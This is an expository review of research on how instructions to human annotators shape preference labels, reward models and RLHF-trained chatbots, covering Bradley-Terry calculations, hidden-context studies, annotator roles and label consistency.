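When a model judges the responses, the developer has to write instructions for it too. Anthropic has published a set of principles for this purpose, which it calls a constitution. The constitution gives outsiders some idea of the behavior Anthropic wants, but human annotators may have worked from different instructions.

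The survey is a working paper by one researcher, last updated in September 2025, and it leaves out several developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral. It also contains at least one misunderstanding. Chalkidis asks how OpenAI's customers could have compared responses without proper guidelines, but the customers only supplied prompts, and the contractors ranked the responses.

Annotators probably had guidelines even where none are documented, since Lambert notes that buyers and suppliers of preference data agree on detailed instructions in advance. Chalkidis cites press reports from 2023 and 2024 that companies outsource this work around the world, mainly to the Global South, but the company documents he examined don't acknowledge it. People outside the companies can't check the guidelines. If a dataset records that an annotator preferred the answer recommending antibiotics for a cold, they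 can't tell whether she missed the error or followed a rule that put helpfulness first.

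## What reward models learn from instructed annotators

A reward model isn't trained on an annotator's reasons for preferring the answer that recommends antibiotics, so an instruction to annotators affects the chatbot only if it changes their labels. The Bradley-Terry model gives the size of this effect for a single pair of answers. Studies of real reward models suggest that this calculation predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

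### From a priority rule to a reward gap

One answer to the question about a cold is true but short, and the other is more detailed but wrong about antibiotics. Suppose annotators get no priority rule and 70% choose the true answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores that best fits these labels is

gap = score of the true answer − score of the detailed answer = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

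If a rule that puts truth first leads 95% of annotators to choose the true answer, the gap rises to ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94. If the rule puts helpfulness first and 95% follow it, 5% choose the true answer and the gap is about −2.94. Reversing the rule therefore changes the sign of the gap but not its size. OpenAI reversed the rule between collecting InstructGPT's training labels and running its final evaluation.

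These figures assume that everyone notices the false claim. If 40% of annotators miss it and choose the detailed answer, and 95% of the others follow the truth-first rule, only 57% choose the true answer (0.6 × 0.95) and the gap shrinks to 0.28. Missed errors make much less difference under the helpfulness-first rule, because annotators who miss the error choose the same answer as those who follow the rule.

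### From the reward gap to the chatbot's answers

Developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, but penalize it for moving away from the model it started as. A setting called β (beta) determines the strength of the penalty. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, give a formula that links a response's reward to its probability when training strikes the best balance between the two aims. Apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt,

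reward = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Subtracting this equation for the detailed answer from the one for the true answer gives

odds after training = odds before training × e^(gap / β)

The odds are the probability of the true answer divided by the probability of the detailed one. The table shows how often the chatbot gives the true answer if it chooses between these two and both were equally likely before training.

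| Annotators who chose the true answer | Gap | β = 2 (strong penalty) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 (weak penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 60% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 81% | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | −2.94 | 19% | 5% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

At β = 1, the chatbot gives each answer as often as annotators chose it. With a weak penalty, it nearly always gives the majority's answer. A rule that raises the majority from 70% to 95% then has little effect, while one that reverses the majority changes almost every answer.

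The starting model matters more when the penalty is strong. If that model gave the detailed answer nine times as often as the true one, training at β = 1 would raise the share of true answers from 10% to 21% with the first set of labels and to 68% with the second, but lower it to 0.6% with the third.

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits this pair exactly and that training reaches the best balance. In practice, a reward model also has to score answers that no annotator has seen, and the labels don't show which feature of an answer made annotators prefer it. In the example, the true answer is also the shorter one, so a reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to favor short answers, even though the rule was about truth.

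### Annotators with different unstated criteria

Without a priority rule, some annotators may put truth first and others helpfulness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns from such mixed labels. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income, the day of the week, or the criterion they used to choose. Differences in how annotators interpret the same instructions are also hidden context, and usually nobody records them.

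Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward model training ranks responses by Borda count, a measure taken from a voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the model can give any response any score.

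This can produce a ranking that most annotators would reject. In an invented example, 60% of annotators put truth first, 40% put helpfulness first, and they compare three answers:

| Answer | Rank if truth comes first | Rank if helpfulness comes first | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no errors | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| Detailed, one small error | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Detailed, one serious error | 3 | 2 | 20% |

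Most annotators prefer the short answer to the one with a small error. But the answer with the small error has the higher Borda count, because everyone prefers it to the one with a serious error. Its best-fitting score is 0.31 points above the short answer's, so the reward model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer it to the short answer, although only 40% do. If the developer had compared only these two answers, the short one would have scored 0.41 points higher. When all annotators use the same criterion, a third answer can't reverse the order of the other two in this way.

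Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If 80% of users have high incomes and prefer other content, the gap in reward is ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.39. The chatbot then learns to leave the grants out, even if the other 20% can't afford college without them. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value of responses from comparisons alone, however many labels it uses. Random inconsistency is less harmful, because the reward model will usually still rank responses by their average value if the errors follow the same distribution for every response.

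They also trained reward models on human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness project, from its harmlessness project, and from both together. Then they tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one.

| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
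|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs, which Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute to the two criteria competing in the same training data. However, the first two models learned from different conversations as well as different criteria, because annotators in the harmlessness project had deliberately provoked harmful replies, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. It also shows only the reward models' preferences, not how often a chatbot trained with them would give harmful answers.

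As a remedy, the researchers propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range can reveal that criteria conflict even if nobody recorded them. When one of these models scored responses by the low end of their ranges, it ranked the harmful response higher in only 13.4% of pairs and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. If the dataset's creators record the criterion behind each label, they can train a separate reward model for each criterion.

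### Teaching people a rule in a grid world

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to testing every step from an instruction to a learned reward. Their participants judged a game instead of text. In the game, a vehicle moves across a grid towards a destination. In one example of the scoring, each move loses one point, a coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants learned the scoring by playing, then compared pairs of short paths that began at the same place.

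The researchers tried to make people's choices follow one of two rules. Partial return is the sum of the points earned along the path. Regret is the number of points lost by not making the best possible moves:

regret of a path = sum over its moves of (best total possible before the move − best total possible after choosing that move)

Suppose the vehicle is ten moves from the destination, so it can finish with at most 50 − 10 = 40 points. One path takes it three moves further away but collects two coins, for a partial return of −1. The other takes it three moves closer and collects nothing, for a partial return of −3. The first path is better by partial return. But the vehicle then needs 13 more moves and can finish with at most −1 + 50 − 13 = 36 points, so the path's regret is 4. The second path still allows a total of 40 points, so its regret is zero, which makes it the better path by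 regret.

In each experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to a partial return group, a regret group, or a control group that they did not steer towards either rule. In the first experiment, they displayed each path's partial return or regret without telling people to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate it. In the third, they taught people in one game and had them judge paths in another. In the fourth, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or "better decision-making" (for regret).

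They then learned a reward function from each group's labels, using the matching rule, and found the best strategy for that function. The last column of the table shows whether strategies learned from a group's labels came close to the best possible score more often than those learned from the control group's labels.

| What changed | Rule | People (steered / control) | Did labels follow the rule more closely? | Was the learned reward better? |
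|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No detectable change | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
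| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

The number on the screen is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward function. Training and rewording are possible in practice. In those experiments, every group labeled the same pairs of paths, so differences between pairs can't explain the results.

Labels from annotators trained on partial return followed that rule significantly better than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from them led to good strategies less often. Judging labels by how well they follow a rule can therefore be misleading. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result to identifiability, meaning that the labels don't determine the reward function well enough. The result contradicts their conclusion that all the training led to better reward functions.

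Training participants on regret did not detectably change their labels in the new game. The researchers suspect that participants were tired, since regret is harder to calculate and those who had learned it reported more trouble focusing. The control group's labels also followed regret fairly closely already, which left less room for improvement. The reward learned from the trained group's labels still looked better than the one learned from the control group's, but this may be partly chance, since the trained group's labels did not follow regret more closely.

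Rewording the question also had an unintended effect in a version of the game where tunnels led to random places. People who read "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved significantly towards regret, but not towards the rule the researchers had in mind. A team that rewords a question therefore has to check which criterion annotators adopt.

The statistical tests compare individual labels, but one person's labels probably resemble each other and most groups had only nine or ten people, so the effects are less certain than the reported p values indicate. The experiments also can't show how large the effect would be for a chatbot. The researchers taught everyone the scoring, so the correct reward function was known, whereas nobody knows one for chatbot answers. The two rules also largely coincide for single answers without later steps.

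### How annotators rank principles

Annotators who compare chatbot answers usually have several loosely worded aims and no formula for weighing them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) examines how annotators use this freedom. It analyzes human labels from Anthropic's harmlessness project and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better response overall, the more helpful one and the safer one.

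Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers used 21 from a public consultation on chatbot principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The consultation's organizers had written these as starting examples. People chose between the responses in each pair, but GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference.

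In about 15 to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favored different responses. These pairs show which principles annotators rank higher. For example, if an annotator picks the response favored by "reject cruelty" over the one favored by "be helpful", "reject cruelty" wins. The researchers converted the win rates into scores similar to chess ratings.

In the harmlessness data, the highest-ranked principles were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, though no principle took priority in every conflict. This order fits a project in which annotators judged harm, so the labels seem to reflect the assigned criterion.

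Buyl and colleagues also counted how often annotators chose a response that no principle favored over one that at least one principle favored. The last two columns of the table show how often a model ranked two principles in the opposite order from the human labels. A random ranking would do this for half of the pairs.

| | Chose against agreeing principles: Anthropic | PKU | Ranked two principles differently from people: Anthropic | PKU |
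|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model based on Llama 3 | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model based on Mistral | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |

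The researchers go too far in calling the choices in the first two columns arbitrary. The annotators did not work from these 21 principles, and the principles count as agreeing even if only one favors a response and the other 20 favor neither. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. Its own preferences went against the agreeing principles less than 1% of the time, but this is unsurprising because it also decided what the principles favored. The 28.9% therefore measures how often people disagreed with GPT-4o's reading of someone else's principles, and some of that disagreement may be due to annotators' carelessness.

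The reward models reproduced the human ranking of principles fairly well. In the Anthropic data, when the principles agreed, the models also went against them less often than people did, possibly because training averages out some individual mistakes.

The language models trained with these reward models did not come closer to the human ranking. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF may not be enough to pass on people's priorities. But they asked the language models to choose the better of two existing responses, whereas RLHF changes the responses a model writes. A model could learn to write responses that the reward model scores highly and still be bad at comparing other models' responses. Comparing the responses a model writes before and after training would test more directly whether RLHF passes on people's priorities.

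### Contested pairs

The calculation at the start of this section predicts a small reward gap when annotators are nearly evenly split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward models behave this way, using the individual human labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties and slight preferences.

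The researchers examined samples of these contested pairs to find out why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes, and the most common were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |

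Three of the researchers assigned these causes after reading the responses, with moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The annotators did not explain their choices. Still, the results suggest that instructions could settle many disagreements. For example, a rule on when to prefer a shorter answer would apply to more of the contested pairs than a rule about errors.

Developers often train on majority votes, which hide such disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained some Bradley-Terry models on majority votes and others on all the individual labels. They then measured how often a strongly contested pair had a smaller reward gap than a pair on which people agreed. This would happen 50% of the time if gap size were unrelated to agreement. On MultiPref, it happened 46% of the time with majority votes and 44% with all labels. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 48% and 49%. Including the dissenting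 labels did not help the models distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones, but it made the models' predictions less decisive in general. On MultiPref pairs where people agreed, for example, the average predicted probability for the model's higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67%.

This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry calculation, which describes the best fit to a pair whose labels are known. Zhang and colleagues tested new pairs, for which a reward model has to predict preferences from the text. If most annotators in the training data like detailed answers, the model may give a much longer answer a much higher score, even when people would disagree about whether the extra length is better. Models that predicted a range of scores were better at recognizing contested pairs (58% to 65% in the researchers' versions), and most were about as accurate at predicting which response annotators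 preferred.

Language models acting as judges also picked a winner about as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. In MultiPref, a judge did so in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed pairs. So a reward model or judge may be decisive without a written rule. If these results also hold for conflicts between criteria, a priority rule would mainly affect which answer scores higher, and the size of the score gap would be a poor guide to how many annotators agreed.

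### Stated criteria, tools and simple scores

In one experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether more detailed instructions lead to better reward models. People labeled three sets of response pairs with increasing amounts of help. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also saw a description of the task, the qualities a good answer should have, and guidelines for that particular pair, all written by language models. For the third, they followed the full protocol, which let them use search engines and AI assistants but left the final judgment to them.

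| What annotators had | Average benchmark score of the reward model | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Stated criteria as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Stated criteria added only 0.7 points. The three sets contained different pairs, and reward models trained on them before the experiment had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so this small gain may not come from the criteria. The full protocol added a further 2.1 points, which is more convincing. That gain fits the evidence that annotators often miss errors they can't check, although the protocol also contained detailed rules for different kinds of tasks. The same people labeled all three sets, so what they learned from one could have carried over to another.

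The finished Skywork reward models depend much more on labels from models than on labels from people. Liu and colleagues trained them on 26 million pairs selected from more than 40 public sources, and only about a million of these came from the stage that involved people. Language models and earlier reward models selected or labeled the rest.

The project also shows that opposed labels in a dataset can cancel out. If half of the labels on conflicting pairs follow a truth-first rule and half a helpfulness-first rule, and 95% of annotators obey each rule, the gap is zero. Liu and colleagues discarded 14 million pairs whose original labels failed their checks. Adding discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6.

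They describe this as correcting preferences, and the benchmark gains suggest that many original labels were wrong by the benchmarks' standards. But some of the reversed labels may have been correct under a different instruction, as when Anthropic's annotators chose the more harmful reply.

He and colleagues found that simple instructions worked better than detailed ones. All the labels in their study came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They built preference pairs from the scores and trained a chatbot on them with direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

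| Instructions for the scoring model | Average benchmark score of the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Score one response | 43.45 |
| Score two responses side by side | 41.47 |
| Two responses, general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two responses, general guidelines, explanation | 41.23 |
| Two responses, fine-grained guidelines, explanation | 40.33 |

The simplest method beat the most detailed one by 3.12 points, but nearly two of those points are the gap between scoring one response at a time and scoring two side by side. Fine-grained guidelines lowered the score by 0.90 points in the last two rows of the results table, which are the best comparison for detail. General guidelines made almost no difference. The table has no margins of error, so it's unclear how much these averages would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

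He et al. suggest that fine-grained guidelines act like a checklist and restrict the scoring model's judgment. Language models also wrote those guidelines, which may therefore have added little that the scoring model could not work out itself. This would fit the legal comparisons in the previous section, where self-written criteria made one model much less accurate but a reference answer helped. The result is a reason to test guidelines before giving them to a model annotator, but it is weak evidence about people, who may learn from a guideline what the developer wants.

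### The same pairs under different instructions

Researchers can isolate an instruction's effect on a reward model by having different groups of people label the same pairs under different instructions, then training a reward model on each set of labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with paths in a grid world. None of the other five studies in this section did it with human labels on chatbot responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues used different pairs for each criterion, as did Liu and colleagues when they tested stated criteria. The study by He and colleagues used labels from a model and trained no separate reward models. Balagopalan and colleagues made a similar comparison for classifiers, training models on factual and rule labels for the same items.

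PKU-SafeRLHF would allow a partial test, because people judged the same pairs of responses for general quality, helpfulness and safety. The three sets of labels imply different rankings of principles. The helpfulness labels reversed the order of 25.6% of the pairs of principles relative to the general labels, and the safety labels reversed 32.1%. Buyl and colleagues trained their own reward models only on the general labels, but a team could train one model on each set and compare the models' scores for new responses.

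To test how a rule for prioritizing truthfulness or helpfulness affects reward models, a team could randomly assign annotators to a truth-first rule, a helpfulness-first rule or no rule. Every group would label the same pairs of responses, in which the two goals conflict, and the team would train a separate reward model on each group's labels. A second truth-first group would show how much reward models differ when only the annotators change. The test pairs should include some in which the true answer is also the longer one, to show whether the reward models have learned to favor truth or just short answers.

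## Whether an instructed label is still the annotator's own judgment

A reward model trained on labels made under a truth-first rule would show how the rule affects the scores, but not whether the annotators agree with it. Suppose an annotator marks a joke about women drivers as harmless, then changes her label to "hateful" after reading guidelines that count any demeaning generalization about a protected group as hateful. She may have overlooked that the joke generalizes about women and would now call it hateful without any guidelines, or she may still find it harmless and only be applying the rule, but the dataset records "hateful" in both cases.

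Some argue that a good briefing clears up misunderstandings and leads to a label the annotator would defend as her own, while others argue that it replaces her view with that of whoever wrote the guidelines.

### Why agreement can't settle the dispute

Instructions can raise agreement by giving annotators a shared understanding of a concept, or by getting them to set their opinions aside and follow the same rule. Röttger and colleagues interpret the kappa of 0.78 in their guideline group as a sign that annotators applied a specified belief instead of their own. This is plausible, since the guidelines told them to disregard their feelings, but nobody asked this group for their own opinions. Comparing those opinions with the labels they gave under the guidelines would have shown how often they applied a rule they disagreed with.

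Agreement can rise when annotators see the expected answers. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, 12 candidate annotators labeled 34 utterances and matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time. After seeing the reference labels and revising their answers, they matched 92.3%. The paper warns that the second figure measures how candidates responded to the reference, not whether they would agree independently.

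Annotators can also move closer to each other while moving away from their own earlier answers. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored some texts a second time. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either annotator's new scores did with their old ones. They may have understood the scale better or adapted to each other. Some convergence was also likely by chance, because the researchers had included texts on which the first scores differed widely, and extreme differences tend to shrink when people repeat a measurement.

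Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed workers, most of whom put the instructions above their own values. These interviews are more direct evidence of compliance, but they involved only nine people.

### Coyne's three roles for annotators

Following instructions is a problem only if annotators are supposed to contribute their own views. In the philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers don't have time to decide, and the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong.

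In the evidence role, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something, which can be a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a drug, or what a community finds offensive. In the authority role, a label counts because of who gave it, as a vote does. A representative group of annotators then settles a question without claiming to have found the correct answer.

| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | Is agreement a sign of quality? | How to combine answers |
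|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which output best fits company policy? | Yes | Usually one label per item |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes | Usually one label per item |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | No | The share who said yes |
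| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be unable to produce this? | No | A fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Coyne mostly discusses the wording of instructions, but the annotators' roles also affect how much designers should instruct them. Under extension, designers should write as many rules as annotators can apply, because they want compliance. Annotators who give evidence about facts need a clear question and perhaps sources, but if the instructions suggest the answer, the labels will only repeat what the designers already believe. When annotators give evidence about a community's views, the instructions should specify the community but not what it finds offensive. Annotators with authority need to know the effects of their decision, but rules on how to decide would take away their independence.

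For this reason, Coyne considers authority incompatible with extension. Designers can't claim that annotators represent the public if they choose annotators who agree with them, calibrate them with worked examples and overrule them when they deviate. He classifies InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, but finds elements in both that don't fit. For example, Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with the crowdworkers in a chat channel. He thinks this mixed the researchers' judgments into the evidence, but grants that it may have been necessary in practice.

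Unclear instructions can also lead annotators to take different roles in the same project. Coyne cites the InstructGPT instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Some annotators might try to guess company policy, while others consult their own values or those of the community. He suggests that this confusion partly explains low agreement in preference data, but he did not test this. The rest of the instructions also define and rank the three terms, so they leave less to interpretation than the sentence he quotes.

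Developers may also misdescribe the annotators' role in public. If a company says independent people judged its chatbot, but those people were applying the company's rules, the company seems less responsible for harmful answers than it is.

Coyne recommends separate annotation for separate kinds of question. Designers could decide on a chatbot's tone and have annotators extend that decision, while a representative group decides whether the chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election. But designers first have to decide what kind of question they are asking. For example, people who think harmfulness is objective will want experts to judge it, while those who think it depends on a community's values will want a survey. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each set of labels when they conflict. Coyne proposes applying the same three roles to that decision,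 but leaves open which one fits.

### Keeping disagreement or applying one standard

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that different labels for the same item can all be plausible. It uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) applies this argument to preference labels and treats the differences as expressing people's diverse values. It also recommends collecting ratings and example answers as well as pairwise choices, which tend to favor assertive responses.

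Individual labels have practical uses too. Röttger and colleagues cite work on abuse detection in which models that learned each annotator's labels separately predicted the combined label better than standard models did. Individual labels can also show where one standard would override many people's judgments. In another study they cite, views on sexually explicit language varied widely across eight countries, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful.

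The best reply to this argument is that it assumes annotators usually give their best judgment on a question they understand. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), which supports publishing individual labels, points out that disagreement can also come from confusing instructions or too few answer choices. For example, if annotators disagree about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird, their labels reflect a gap in the instructions, not a difference in values. The paper therefore recommends an "unsure" option and space for comments.

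A strong argument for one written standard is accountability. Röttger and colleagues note that people can read, challenge and reject a belief that is written into guidelines. If a platform deletes a user's post, the user can ask which rule the post broke, but there is no such rule to cite when the decision comes from a model trained on thousands of private opinions.

A published standard can still be unfair. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines can disregard minority views if marginalized people have no part in writing them. An annotator who follows a rule they think is wrong also gives the same label as one who supports it, so their objection isn't recorded. A team could ask for both the label the rule requires and the annotator's own view. This takes more time, and the answer to one question may influence the other, but the team gets consistent labels and a record of who disagrees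 with the rule.

### Answers without a settled opinion

Both sides of the dispute assume that the annotator had an opinion before she read the instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. They distinguish four kinds of response:

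| Kind of response | What the annotator does | Main test | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having an opinion | Repeat the item later | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask about the same content in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
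| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or reads carelessly | Reverse the order of the responses | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expresses her values or taste | Check that her answers pass these tests and fit her answers to related items | Use the answer for training |

If an annotator forms her opinion on the spot, a definition may determine what she notices without overriding any earlier view. An instruction can also clear up a misunderstanding. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, a definition would make them answer the same question without changing what either values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that their consistency tests can't detect such differences in meaning, because each person may apply her own meaning consistently. They recommend interviews or statistical comparisons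 of how different groups respond to the same items.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, the prompt was "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", which the same person rated 10, 50 and 100.

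These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, since the researchers selected all 44 cases for inconsistency. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting or similar exchange and so counted all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. They don't mention matching the earlier conversation either, and the same "you're welcome" might reasonably get a higher score after good advice than after bad advice.

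The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear. The main results report inconsistency in 19.9% of 683 pairs of similar items, while an appendix reports it in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The two versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and one person rated them 100 and 0. However, only one researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and some people might not consider the reactor prompts equally dangerous, since one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown.

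Ghafouri and colleagues measured annotators' inconsistency by how much each person's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm, adjusted for how that person used the scale. More consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so some of the annotators filtered out may have been distinguishing between them. The filter would then make the labels stricter without anyone having chosen a stricter standard. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve reward models.

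The paper also reports a small survey on wording, with 15 people and two pairs of equivalent prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, but the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Only two people (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. This fits poorly with the average shift, since those two would have needed very large changes to offset the smaller ones of the other 13. The survey therefore adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

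### Changed answers under unchanged instructions

To find out whether an instruction changed someone's label, researchers need to know how often labels change without one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a recent estimate. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries, and one answer in each pair used stored information about them. They were asked which answer they would prefer to receive, so they did not have to apply anyone else's standard.

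Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The share was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though this difference could easily be due to chance. In some of the other 24 comparisons, participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the opposite answer. With only ten participants, the true rate could be quite different from 68%.

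Other judgments seem more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on form, on meaning and overall, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. These averages can't be converted into a share of unchanged preferences, but they suggest that stability depends on what annotators are asked to judge.

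Researchers rarely measure test-retest consistency. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported it. One practitioner interviewed for the paper said that people's understanding of what they are measuring changes as they label, so a changed answer may reflect learning. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that retesting takes time and money, and can increase carelessness and lower the standards of tired annotators.

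Unstable labels can also go unnoticed in a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed preference labels at random before training. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but in the smaller of two reward models, reversing about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses.

### Tests of insight and compliance

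Several tests could help to distinguish a changed opinion from compliance:

| Test | If the annotator changed her mind | If she only complied |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the instructions and repeat the items | She keeps the new label | She returns to her old label |
| Ask for her own view separately | It matches the instructed label | It differs from the instructed label |
| Give her new items and ask for her own view | She applies the same reasons | She judges as she did before the instructions |
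| Let annotators discuss the item, then vote in private | She votes as she did in the discussion | She returns to her earlier view |

A test that withdraws the instructions needs a comparison group that never received them, because some answers change anyway. Suppose a rule changes 30 yes-or-no labels, and people repeat a choice 68% of the time, as in the memory study. After the rule is withdrawn, about 20 of the new labels should remain if it changed what people think (30 × 0.68), and about 10 should remain by chance if they only complied (30 × 0.32).

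People can also keep labeling the same way out of habit, as with the novices who stayed cautious about reporting blast cells and the people who kept rejecting unfair offers after they had stopped training an AI. Lasting effects like these don't show that people understood something new.

Asking annotators whether they endorse a label is a weak test of whether it is their own judgment if they can see the label. In Wu's main experiment, 50 people compared pairs of chatbot responses and chose the better one in each. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice, and they had to justify it. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

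This shows that people may defend a label they never chose, but not that participants had adopted the other preference. Some of their justifications still fitted their original choice, and others may have forgotten which response they had chosen, since the page showed only one. A team should therefore ask for the annotator's own view without showing her the instructed label, preferably after a delay. Matching answers given with the definition in view, as in the survey by Ross and colleagues, are also weak evidence of endorsement.

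New items test whether annotators have understood the reasons for a rule or only remember its examples. In the grid-world experiments, training on partial return carried over to a new game, but training on regret did not detectably carry over. Annotators can also apply a rule to new cases while disagreeing with it, so researchers who use new items also have to ask annotators for their own view.

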